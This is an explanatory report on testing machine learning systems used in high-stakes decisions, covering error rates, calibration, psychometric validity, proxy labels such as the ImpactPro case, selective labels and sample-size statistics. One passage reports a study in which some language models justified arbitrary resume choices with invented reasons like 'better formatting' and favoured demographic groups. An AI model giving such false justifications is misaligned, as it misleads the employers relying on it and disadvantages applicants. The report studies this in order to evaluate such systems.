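# Testing the validity and reliability of machine learning systems used in high-stakes decisions

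## What does it mean to call a decision system valid and reliable?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of from rules a programmer writes. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use it to decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a diagnosis or a visit from a fraud investigator. These are high-stakes decisions, meaning they materially affect a person's health, liberty, income, work or access to services. An organisation that tests the software beforehand usually gets its results as percentages. Whether those percentages support a claim about the software depends on what the testers compared and what the claim is. Much of the vocabulary for judging this, especially the term "validity", comes from psychological testing, where researchers have argued over it for a century.

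### From past cases to a decision

A hypothetical benefits agency that wants to catch fraudulent claims illustrates the parts of such a system. The agency starts with training data, which consists of files on past claims. Each file contains some recorded facts (the amount, the size of the household, the date of the last job) and a label, fraudulent or honest. A learning algorithm adjusts a formula, called the model, until its output fits the labels closely. For each new claim, the model returns a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the estimated chance of fraud. The agency picks a threshold, say 0.2, and the software flags every claim that scores above it. Staff, not the model, then choose the action, which may be sending a letter, calling the claimant in for an interview or stopping the payments.

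The ordinary test examines only the step from the recorded facts to the score or flag. Testers hold back some labelled cases, run the finished model on them and compare its output with the reference standard, the labels they treat as correct. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) explains what this procedure, the holdout method, estimates. Testers compute the average gap between output and label over n test cases, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the model's output on a case with recorded facts xᵢ, yᵢ is the label and ℓ measures the gap between the two. This figure estimates the average gap over the whole population that the cases came from. The estimate is sound if the test cases played no part in building the model, if they are independent draws from a single unchanging population, and if there are enough of them. Weaker conditions are sometimes enough, though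 the margin of error may then grow.

None of this measures whether the labels are correct or what happens to people after a decision. If investigators wrongly labelled an honest claim as fraudulent, a model that repeats their mistake is scored as correct. The result is also the same whether a flag leads to a polite letter or to the claimant losing all the money in their bank account.

### The fraud screen in numbers

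Suppose the agency tests its screen on 10,000 claims, of which 500 are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of cases that truly have the property being tested for, is 5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Honest | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent claims that the screen flags (400 of 500, or 80%). Specificity is the share of honest claims that it leaves alone (8,550 of 9,500, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that it flags, which is the other 10%. Each measure is calculated along a row of the table and takes as given whether a claim is fraudulent, which the agency does not know about a new claim.

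A caseworker with a flagged claim on the desk needs a figure from the first column. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is 400 out of 1,350, or about 30%. So the screen catches four frauds in five, and seven in ten of the claims it flags are honest. There is no contradiction here, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by nineteen to one and a small share of a large group is still a lot of people. In general,

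positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)),

which for the screen is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095), or 0.296.

Accuracy, the share of all claims that the screen gets right, is (400 + 8,550) ÷ 10,000, or 89.5%. A rule that flags nobody would score 95%, because it would be right about all 9,500 honest claims, yet it would catch no fraud. It scores higher because accuracy counts a missed fraud and a false flag as one error each. Hand and Khan (2020) observed in *Validating and Verifying AI Systems* that most assessments of how well machine learning methods diagnose use the misclassification rate (one minus accuracy), often in settings where the two errors are not equally serious. The fraud screen catches 400 frauds that flagging nobody would miss, but it also wrongly flags 950 honest claims, so it is better than flagging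 nobody only if the agency considers a missed fraud more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false flag. The agency has to make that judgement itself, because the test data do not measure how bad each error is.

Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, also matters when staff read the score itself and not just the flag. If the model gives 1,000 claims a score of 0.30 and about 300 of them prove fraudulent, the score is calibrated at that level. If only 150 do, it overstates the risk by a factor of two. A model that gives every claim a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated on the agency's data, where 5% of claims are fraudulent, but it is useless because it cannot distinguish one claim from another. A model can also be poorly calibrated and still flag the right claims. If the agency halves both the scores of a calibrated model and the threshold, the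 software flags the same claims as before, with the same sensitivity and specificity, but a score of 0.15 now corresponds to a 30% risk of fraud.

Calibrated scores can still treat groups differently. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites a 2017 result by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues on groups with different base rates. Except in a few cases, such as perfect prediction, scores that are calibrated within each group cannot also match across groups in both their average for fraudulent claims and their average for honest claims.

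### Validation, verification and reliability

Validation means gathering evidence that a system is fit for a stated use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a similar definition, taken from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in its guidance on AI risk. Verification is narrower and means checking that the builders followed the specification. Hand and Khan informally describe validation as answering the right question and verification as finding the right answer to it. At the benefits agency, verification should catch a threshold mistyped as 0.02 instead of 0.2. Validation must address whether a score that reflects past investigations is a suitable ground for stopping payments.

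The line between verification and validation is less clear for learned software. Ordinary programs come with a written specification, but for a learned component the data serve as the specification, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains, and it is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input. Engineers also don't know how to define formally what it means for an image to contain a car. Verification therefore relies on testing, and the same holdout test may be used as evidence for both verification and validation. Machine learning practitioners also often use "validation" for a check that predictions are accurate enough, as in "cross-validation". Hand and Khan would rather call that check evaluation. A vendor who describes a model as validated may mean only that it passed such a check.

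"Reliability" has two meanings as well. In the engineering definition that NIST adopts, a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Psychologists use the word to mean consistency when a measurement is repeated. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* adds that no test-taker is completely consistent, so some measurement error always remains. If a fraud screen never crashes but scores the same claim at 0.15 on Monday and 0.25 on Tuesday, on opposite sides of the threshold, it is reliable in the engineering sense but not in the psychological one.

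Reliability, in the sense that bears on validity, means consistency. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) apply this sense to decision software, where it covers agreement between occasions, between two people interpreting the same prediction, and between two models trained separately for the same task. They treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. Scores that vary at random cannot be measuring anything, and even perfectly consistent scores may be measuring the wrong thing.

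### Where the idea of validity comes from

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should investigate before anyone publishes a psychological test. The committee distinguished four types of validity. A test has predictive validity if its scores correlate with an outcome measured later, and concurrent validity if they correlate with one measured at about the same time. It has content validity if its questions fairly sample the field they are supposed to cover. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains the committee's main innovation, construct validity, which applies when no outcome or field of questions adequately defines the quality the tester is interested in. Cronbach and Meehl use "construct" to mean an attribute that researchers postulate in people and expect to show up in test performance,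 such as anxiety or the ability to plan experiments.

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Anyone using the test only to forecast sweating needs just that correlation and a description of the experiment. Claiming that test X measures proneness to anxiety requires further studies, because the scores might equally reflect academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl imagine that such studies find a correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness, but negligible correlations with social class and career aims. The first two findings fit anxiety, and the other two make ambition an unlikely explanation. In these terms, a holdout test of a machine learning model is a study of predictive or concurrent validity. It measures how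 well the model's scores match a chosen outcome, but further studies are needed to establish what trait, if any, the scores measure.

Cronbach and Meehl also doubted that the outcome a test is correlated with always deserves to be treated as the standard. They describe a psychiatrist whose ratings of "compulsive rigidity" are used to validate a new test. Asked about one easy-going patient, the psychiatrist says the rating moved towards "rigid" because the man had leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. The new test might well sample the trait as well as that one act does. An investigator's finding of fraud is also a judgement from partial evidence, and a label can represent something other than what the decision depends on.

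Later theorists combined the separate types of validity into one. Messick argued in his 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of the meaning people give to test scores and the actions they base on them, rather than of the test itself. Evidence about the social consequences of testing therefore counts too. Messick named two ways a measurement can go wrong. It can leave out important parts of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or it can pick up something outside the construct (construct-irrelevant variance).

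One of Messick's illustrations shows how a test can be reliable without being valid. If the questions in a school exam are needlessly hard to read, students who know the subject but read poorly get low marks. They would get similar marks on a similar exam a week later, because their reading would not have changed. Both sets of marks would understate their knowledge of the subject, so repeating the exam would not reveal the problem.

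The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the testing profession's guidelines, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a proposed use. The guidelines come from the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). A joint committee has been revising them, and AERA and NCME asked their members for comments at a conference in 2026.

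Critics of including both interpretation and use in one definition hold that what a score means and whether anyone should act on it are separate matters, and that using a single word for both invites confusion. Shepard (2016) defends the combined definition, arguing that people design a test with a use in mind and that research into its validity has to concentrate on that use. Shepard's position seems more practical for decision software, since people score benefit claims in order to make decisions about them. The critics' distinction is still useful. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that a sound interpretation of a score does not by itself justify using it for a decision, and that a reason against using it in some setting need not discredit the interpretation.

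### Construct, internal and external validity

Writers on decision software commonly group the evidence under construct, internal and external validity. Construct validity concerns whether the output measures what it is said to measure. If the agency's label "fraudulent" also covers people who misread a form, the score partly measures trouble with forms. Internal and external validity come from the theory of experiments. Coston and colleagues explain that internal validity is the degree to which a study's claims hold in its own setting, and external validity is the degree to which they hold outside it.

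Mukundan and colleagues broaden internal validity to cover any flaw in the data or study design that undermines the conclusion. Leakage is a typical example. Suppose the claim files contain a field that clerks fill in only after an investigation has begun. A model could score very well in the test by using that field, which will be blank on every new claim. For the fraud screen, external validity is whether the 80% and the 90% hold for next year's claimants or in another region.

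A hiring case from the same paper shows that a system can be accurate without supporting the claims people base on its scores. An employer's model predicts which recruits will stay for a year, and it has done well on past employees. Managers take a low score as a sign of poor diligence and want to reject low scorers automatically. Mukundan and colleagues separate three claims: that the applicant is likely to leave, that the applicant lacks diligence, and that rejecting such applicants improves recruitment. Testing on past employees supports only the first claim, and strictly only for the kind of people the firm used to hire. How long people stay also depends on working conditions and what other jobs are available, so even if every forecast came true, the firm would not know who was diligent.

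Sometimes it takes little inference to get from a model's prediction to what it means. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. A 2016 study by Varun Gulshan and colleagues found that a model detected it in retinal photographs with high sensitivity and specificity, measured against the judgement of ophthalmologists. The disease has a clinical definition and the photographs show its signs, so there is good reason to think the output means what it appears to mean. Deciding whether a particular clinic should use the output to refer patients still requires evidence from that clinic.

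### Three uses of the same test result

The agency may want to use its 10,000 test cases to justify adopting the screen. Averages are the right sort of evidence for this because the agency is choosing between procedures. If staff investigated 1,350 claims at random, they would expect to find about 68 frauds, compared with the screen's 400. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, say that a decision rule based on a score must also reflect the costs and benefits of acting, be fair across subgroups, and not harm the wider system.

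To rely on the screen for a class of cases, such as claims from self-employed people, the agency needs results for that class, based on enough claims to be informative. The screen could have a specificity of 90% across all honest claims but a much lower one among honest claims from the self-employed.

The 30% figure is not enough to justify stopping one claimant's payments. It describes 1,350 flagged claims taken together, 950 of them honest, and the test doesn't show whether hers is one of the honest ones. She may resemble past fraudsters on every recorded fact but differ in something no form asked about. Mukundan and colleagues accept that evidence about other people can inform a forecast about one person, but they say the institution must show that those people are a relevant comparison and that it has read the result correctly. To defend stopping her payments, the agency would have to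 do that and also produce evidence about the claim itself, such as a payslip or bank record that contradicts it.

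## Does the system measure what the decision depends on?

The benefits agency wants to stop paying people who commit fraud, but its model learned from what investigators wrote in old files. First, an investigator turns what happened into a recorded label. The agency then reads the label as a sign of some property of the claimant, such as dishonesty. Finally, it treats that property as a reason to stop payments. A holdout test only compares the model's output with the recorded labels, so it checks none of these three steps.

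### From label to property to decision

A model's target is the outcome it learns to predict. The target is often a proxy, a recorded outcome that stands in for a property nobody recorded. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists the property, the proxy and the decision for each of eight systems, including these five.

| System | Property of interest | Recorded target | Decision |
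|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk if released before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release, or the amount of bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or several referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining the firm | Whether to hire or interview |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
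| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Whether to offer extra care |

Any of these proxies can differ from the property. Mukundan and colleagues point out that an arrest record reflects surveillance, detection and record-keeping as well as offending. A label may be wrong, it may correctly record something other than the property, or it may exist for only some of the people concerned. Making a model match the labels more closely does not fix any of these problems.

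Social scientists have several ways to test whether a label captures the property it stands for, and Coston and colleagues adapt them to decision software. For content evidence, experts judge whether the label covers the property. Coston and colleagues suggest first asking what decision-makers would ask an oracle, then comparing that with the recorded outcomes. Staff who screen calls to a child welfare hotline would ask whether the child will suffer harm in the next year. Their records show whether someone called again about the same child, which can happen without any harm and may not happen even when harm continues.

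Convergent evidence is a correlation with another measure of the same property. It is weak if both measures share a flaw, as two ratings by the same biased manager would. Discriminant evidence shows that the measure is distinct from measures of related properties. Psychologists struggled to find such evidence for their measures of social intelligence because the scores correlated highly with mental alertness. For predictive evidence, the Allegheny tool's developers reported that children with higher scores for the risk of removal from home were also more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury later. This evidence is useful because hospitals, not the child welfare agency, record the injuries.

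Even a strong correlation between a system's scores and a property does not show that the decision should be based on that property. For example, a perfect measure of medical need would not show that the neediest patients gain most from extra care.

### Health spending in place of health need

ImpactPro, made by Optum, became the best-known example of a misleading proxy. US health systems used software of this kind to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments to people with complex conditions. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores, input data and later outcomes of primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically nominated patients above the 97th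 percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The model predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with illness, they found that Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

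The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, by about $1,801 a year at a given number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understated Black patients' needs. To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

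They also trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the rest. Among patients above the 97th percentile, the Black share was 14.1% when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The models differed much less in predictive performance, so a developer comparing accuracy figures would have had little warning of how much the label changed the Black share of the top group. For example, patients in the cost model's top group accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the chronic-conditions model.

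Optum repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a 2019 news report reposted by the AI Incident Database. The 84% figure also relies on a proxy for health, because chronic conditions are counted from diagnosis records, which probably miss some illness in people who see doctors less often.

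Later researchers used the case to develop checks on labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets With Subgroup Learnability* (2025) presents AEquity, a method that compares candidate labels using small samples. In this case, 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the less biased label. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed conventional tests of construct or predictive validity. That is plausible if the test pools all patients, since sicker people cost more on average. But comparing scores with illness separately by race is also a test of convergent validity, and it revealed the problem with using cost.

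Detecting diabetic retinopathy avoids most of these difficulties, because medical knowledge links retinal photographs to the disease and specialists can grade every photograph in the test set, regardless of what a clinic decided about the patient. The grades are still imperfect, because specialists disagree about some photographs and some are of poor quality. Mukundan and colleagues suggest having several specialists read each photograph.

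### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender cannot grade its rejected applicants in the same way. It learns who defaults only among the people it lends to, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 600 get loans and 60 of those default. The default rate among borrowers is 10%. If r is the share of the 400 rejected applicants who would have defaulted, the rate for all applicants is

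0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × r.

The records contain no information about r, the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted, so r could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall default rate therefore lies anywhere from 6% (60 defaults in 1,000) to 46% (460 in 1,000). Adding more applicants of the same kind would not narrow the range, because its width equals the share of applicants rejected.

Courts see re-arrests only among defendants they release, and child welfare agencies see removals from home only in cases they investigate. Developers often train and test models on these cases as if they represented everyone. Coston and colleagues cite a consumer lending study in which differences in a model's performance between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants.

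The most direct remedy is to approve some rejected applicants at random. If the lender approves 100 of the 400 by lottery and 25 of them default, it can estimate r at 25% and the overall rate at 16%, with some sampling error. The estimate assumes that staff respect the lottery and offer the usual loan terms. The lottery also costs money, and a court would find it much harder to justify releasing defendants this way.

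Differences between strict and lenient decision-makers can serve as a natural experiment. Suppose a strict loan officer handled the 1,000 applicants, while chance sent another 1,000 to a lenient officer, who approved 800, of whom 120 defaulted. Had everyone in the lenient officer's group been approved, the default rate would have been between 12% and 32%. If chance made the two groups alike, the true rate must lie within both officers' ranges, which narrows the estimate from between 6% and 46% to between 12% and 32%. This assumes that the officer affects repayment only through the decision to approve, so the comparison fails if the lenient officer also offers easier terms. If the lender also assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, it can estimate the default rate among the extra 200 borrowers as 30%, since they account for 60 more defaults.

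Without either design, the lender can compare rejected applicants with approved ones whose files look the same. This works if the files contain everything that influenced both approval and repayment, which is doubtful if loan officers acted on impressions from an interview. A more cautious lender can set limits on how wrong that assumption might be. If it assumes that rejected applicants would default at one to three times the borrowers' rate, r is between 10% and 30%, and the overall rate is between 10% and 18%. The range is narrower only because of this assumption about r.

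Sometimes the earlier decision also changes the outcome. A child welfare investigation may lead to support that makes a child safer. A model trained on what happened afterwards may score similar families as low risk and recommend against investigating them, even though they are likely to benefit. Coston and colleagues explain that the model should instead predict what would happen if the agency took no action, which can be observed only in cases where it took none.

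### Why more data may not reveal the property

Even complete records can leave the property undetermined. Mukundan and colleagues express this in symbols. Let o stand for everything observed about a case, including its outcome, and z for a hidden property. The records reveal p(o), how often each combination of observations occurs. An account of the hidden property adds q(z | o), the probability of each value of z given the observations. Together they give

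p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o).

For any o, the probabilities q(z | o) sum to 1, so summing p(o, z) = p(o)q(z | o) over all values of z gives p(o), whichever q one chose. Every choice of q therefore fits the records equally well. Statisticians call a property non-identifiable when the observations and the accepted assumptions allow more than one possibility.

Suppose the benefits agency's label records only that a claim contained a false statement, and 500 of 10,000 files have that label. If 90% of those claimants lied and the rest misread the form, 450 people lied; if only 40% lied, 200 did. The files would be the same in both cases, so a model's test results would be too. Doubling the number of files would double both counts without showing which is correct.

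The argument is sound, but it applies only when nothing restricts q. In retinopathy, knowledge of the disease restricts q. The agency could restrict it with a different kind of evidence, for example by testing how often honest people misread the form. Cronbach and Meehl's further studies of test X served the same purpose. If the evidence leaves a range of possibilities, Mukundan and colleagues would ask whether the proposed action is justified across all of it. Under that test, the agency could justify asking claimants to check their forms but not accusing them of lying.

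### Job applicants with a known right answer

Testers can avoid some of these problems by constructing cases whose right answer they already know. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this for large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems that employers increasingly use to sort applications. They collected 186 job descriptions and extracted the required and preferred qualifications from each. For every job, they had an LLM write a resume that met exactly the requirements. They made stronger versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications, and weaker versions by removing one to three required ones. In each pair of resumes, one applicant had all of the other's qualifications and at least one more.

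Nine models compared the pairs and could choose an applicant or abstain. For four of them, the table gives the share of pairs in which the model picked the better applicant. Where there are two figures, each is for resumes written by a different LLM.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87%, 93% | 97%, 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83%, 90% | 93%, 98% | 98%, 99% |
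| GPT-4o mini | 50%, 59% | 74%, 90% | 86%, 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44%, 50% | 66%, 77% | 76%, 88% |

For the median model, 93% of errors were abstentions, in which the model declined to choose, although the small Llama 3.1 8B more often picked the weaker applicant. Abstaining does less harm if a person then reads both resumes, but an employer that forces the software to rank everyone loses that protection.

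The researchers also made pairs of resumes with the same qualifications but different wording and different signals of race or gender, such as names or awards. The right response was to abstain. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained in 99% of pairs, GPT-5 in 98% and Llama 3.1 8B in 18%. Some models justified an arbitrary choice by citing "better formatting" even though the two resumes had similar formatting. Castleman and colleagues also found that several models favoured some groups when forced to choose, which is the kind of disparity that auditors of hiring tools look for.

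The share of correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points on anonymised real resumes from an internet forum, so the main results probably overstate how well the models would do in actual hiring. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, as larger and newer models generally did in this test. The study judged choices against the job advertisement and did not test whether the advertised qualifications predict good work, so an LLM could get a high score by following a badly written advertisement.

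### When the output is text

A written summary makes dozens of claims, unlike the single choice a resume screener returns, and a reader may act on any of them. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo on summarising the doctor's note from each of 100 randomly chosen visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Two emergency medicine residents checked each summary against the note, section by section, and settled disagreements by consensus or with a senior doctor.

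The researchers counted three kinds of error. An inaccuracy contradicted the note, a hallucination added something that was not in it, and an omission left out something clinically relevant. Only 10% of GPT-4's summaries contained an inaccuracy, but 42% contained a hallucination and 47% an omission. A third had no errors. If the researchers had checked only for inaccuracies, GPT-4 would have seemed fairly safe.

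The number of errors is also a poor measure of their importance. A senior doctor rated each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. But one GPT-4 summary listed vertigo, probably caused by a stroke, as the diagnosis for a patient with migraine. The doctor rated that error 6, meaning potential for severe permanent harm. Another summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for stroke.

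Some of the hallucinations came from the test itself. The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes to protect privacy, and in 15 of the 48 hallucinations that the researchers categorised, GPT-4 filled in a removed passage. Doctors using complete notes would not have that problem. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, so the percentages do not show how current models perform. The method remains useful because it involves checking each claim in the text and considering what would happen if someone relied on it.

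The doctor's note was the reference standard, so a summary that repeated a mistake in the note would count as correct. The study also did not compare the models with doctors writing their own summaries, but Mukundan and colleagues cite a separate study of hospital inpatients that did. In that study, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries were more concise and coherent than the physicians', but they were less comprehensive and contained more errors.

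### The case against predicting people's futures

Wang and colleagues generalize from failures like ImpactPro's to a class of systems they call "predictive optimization", which use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. Loan scoring fits this definition, but retinopathy detection does not, since it identifies a disease the patient already has. They compiled 47 applications from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight closely. They list seven recurring flaws, including a mismatch between the prediction target and the property the decision depends on, and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems.

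In their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues call such systems "presumptively illegitimate" and say that developers should have to show why a system is not harmful. In the 2024 journal version, they say instead that the approach fails on its own terms. Their example is a fictional state that replaces its minimum driving age with a predicted risk of accidents. Because accidents are rare, the developers train the model on speeding violations, and it improves safety much less than they expected. The training data also includes no drivers under 16.

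The case for a presumption against prediction depends largely on whether developers can fix a bad target. Obermeyer and colleagues thought they could, and the 84% reduction supports them. But the hospital had records of illness as well as spending. Courts have no comparable record of undetected crimes, and employers have none of how rejected applicants would have performed, so the presumption is more convincing in those settings than in healthcare.

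Defenders of prediction reply that the alternative is usually human judgement, which Wang and colleagues themselves describe as noisy, costly and biased. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) draws on studies comparing human and statistical prediction, which date back to a 1928 study of parole in Illinois and have mostly favoured statistical prediction. Doctors did little to correct ImpactPro's scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked randomly among patients with similar scores. Mukundan and colleagues add that interviews and work samples need validation too. Castleman and colleagues built their own test cases partly because past hiring decisions were a poor standard of correctness.

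The reply shows that removing the model does not remove the measurement problem, but it does not show that the model's target is a good one. An employer could fail to validate both its software and its interviewers. Explicit rules are another option. A minimum driving age is not meant to measure how careful a particular teenager is, and legislators can openly defend it as a compromise. But rules are often crude, and officials rarely test whether they work. Wang and colleagues respond that simple scoring formulas, which staff can work out by hand, can often match machine learning's accuracy. Such a formula would still need a defensible target, and one that predicted health spending would have misled the hospital in the same way.

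## How much can a test of limited size prove about error rates?

Even if the benefits agency has found a defensible target and its investigators label every claim correctly, it has tested its screen on a sample of only 10,000 claims. It wants to know how often the screen will be wrong about all claims like these. Another sample of the same size would have given somewhat different error rates.

### From a count to a range

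If the screen wrongly flags each honest claim with probability p, independently of the others, the binomial distribution gives the chance of exactly k false flags among n honest claims:

P(k) = [n! ÷ (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The agency knows k and n and wants p, so statisticians work backwards. A 95% confidence interval runs from the rate at which a count as high as k would turn up only 2.5% of the time, to the rate at which a count as low as k would turn up only 2.5% of the time. When errors and correct results are both plentiful, a simpler formula comes close:

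k/n ± 1.96 × √[(k/n)(1 − k/n) ÷ n].

With 950 false flags among 9,500 honest claims, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate is 9.4% to 10.6%. With 400 of 500 frauds caught, the interval for sensitivity is 76.5% to 83.5%. The second interval is nearly six times as wide, mostly because the sample contains so few frauds. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

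The 95% confidence level means that if the agency repeated the whole test many times on fresh samples, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. The agency cannot tell whether its own interval is one of them.

### No errors in 300 cases

The simpler formula breaks down when a test finds no errors, because it then gives a range of 0% ± 0. The binomial distribution still works. A system with error rate p gets through n independent cases without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that fits a clean test reasonably well is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

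(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If a system makes no errors in n independent test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound p on its error rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A vendor whose system made no errors in 300 cases can claim an error rate below about 1%, and 3,000 cases without errors support a claim of about 0.1%. At a 1% error rate, an agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year would get about 1,000 wrong. A single error among the 300 cases raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

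### Small groups inside a large test

A sample of 10,000 claims can still include too few people from a particular group to measure that group's error rate precisely. Suppose the sample includes 100 honest self-employed claimants and the screen flags 10 of them. The measured rate is 10%, the same as for other honest claimants, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 18%. The screen might flag honest self-employed people half as often as other honest claimants, or nearly twice as often. To estimate their rate to within two percentage points, the agency would need about 860 honest self-employed claimants in the sample.

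Estimates of sensitivity are even less certain. At a base rate of 5%, a sample with 100 honest self-employed claimants contains about five fraudulent ones. If the screen catches four of the five, the 95% interval for its sensitivity in that group runs from 28% to 99%. The agency can narrow this interval by testing extra claims from small groups, as long as it weights the groups by their real shares when it calculates overall figures. If it calculates 95% intervals for 20 groups, it should also expect about one of them to miss the true rate by chance.

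### Three thousand photographs from thirty clinics

All these formulas treat each case as a separate piece of information. Suppose a team tests a retinal screening model on 3,000 photographs, 100 from each of 30 clinics. Photographs from one clinic share a camera, a technician and a local population, so a model that misreads one of them is more likely to misread the others. Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if results from the same clinic are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are all identical. With m cases in each cluster, n cases carry about as much information as

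n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Even with ρ at only 0.05, the 3,000 photographs are worth about 500, and a clean test would support an upper bound of 0.6% instead of 0.1%. More photographs from the same clinics would hardly help, since the effective number can never exceed 30 ÷ 0.05, or 600. The team needs more clinics. The same goes for a fraud test in which a few claimants account for many of the files.

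A team that asks a language model 100 questions ten times each collects 1,000 answers but has sampled only 100 questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating the questions can estimate benchmark accuracy very precisely. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because the estimate also depends on which questions were in the set, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An employer that will use a model to screen future resumes needs to know its generalized accuracy.

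NIST compared methods on results from 22 models and three benchmarks, and found that a statistical model that also estimates each question's difficulty often gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. This approach requires extra assumptions about how difficulty varies, but evaluators can check some of them against the data.

### Failures too rare to count

A fraud screen makes ordinary mistakes often enough for testers to measure them, but the most serious failures of other systems, such as a missed stroke or a fatal crash, may be so rare that no affordable test would contain one. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Treating each mile as an independent trial, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence,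 that its death rate was no higher. This is the rule of three again, since 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the easiest case because it assumes a perfect record. The table gives the miles needed for this case and two harder ones.

| What the test must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
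|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes 80% power, meaning that a fleet that really is 20% safer would have an 80% chance of passing the test. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only about 50%. Measuring how safe cars are takes more miles as they become safer.

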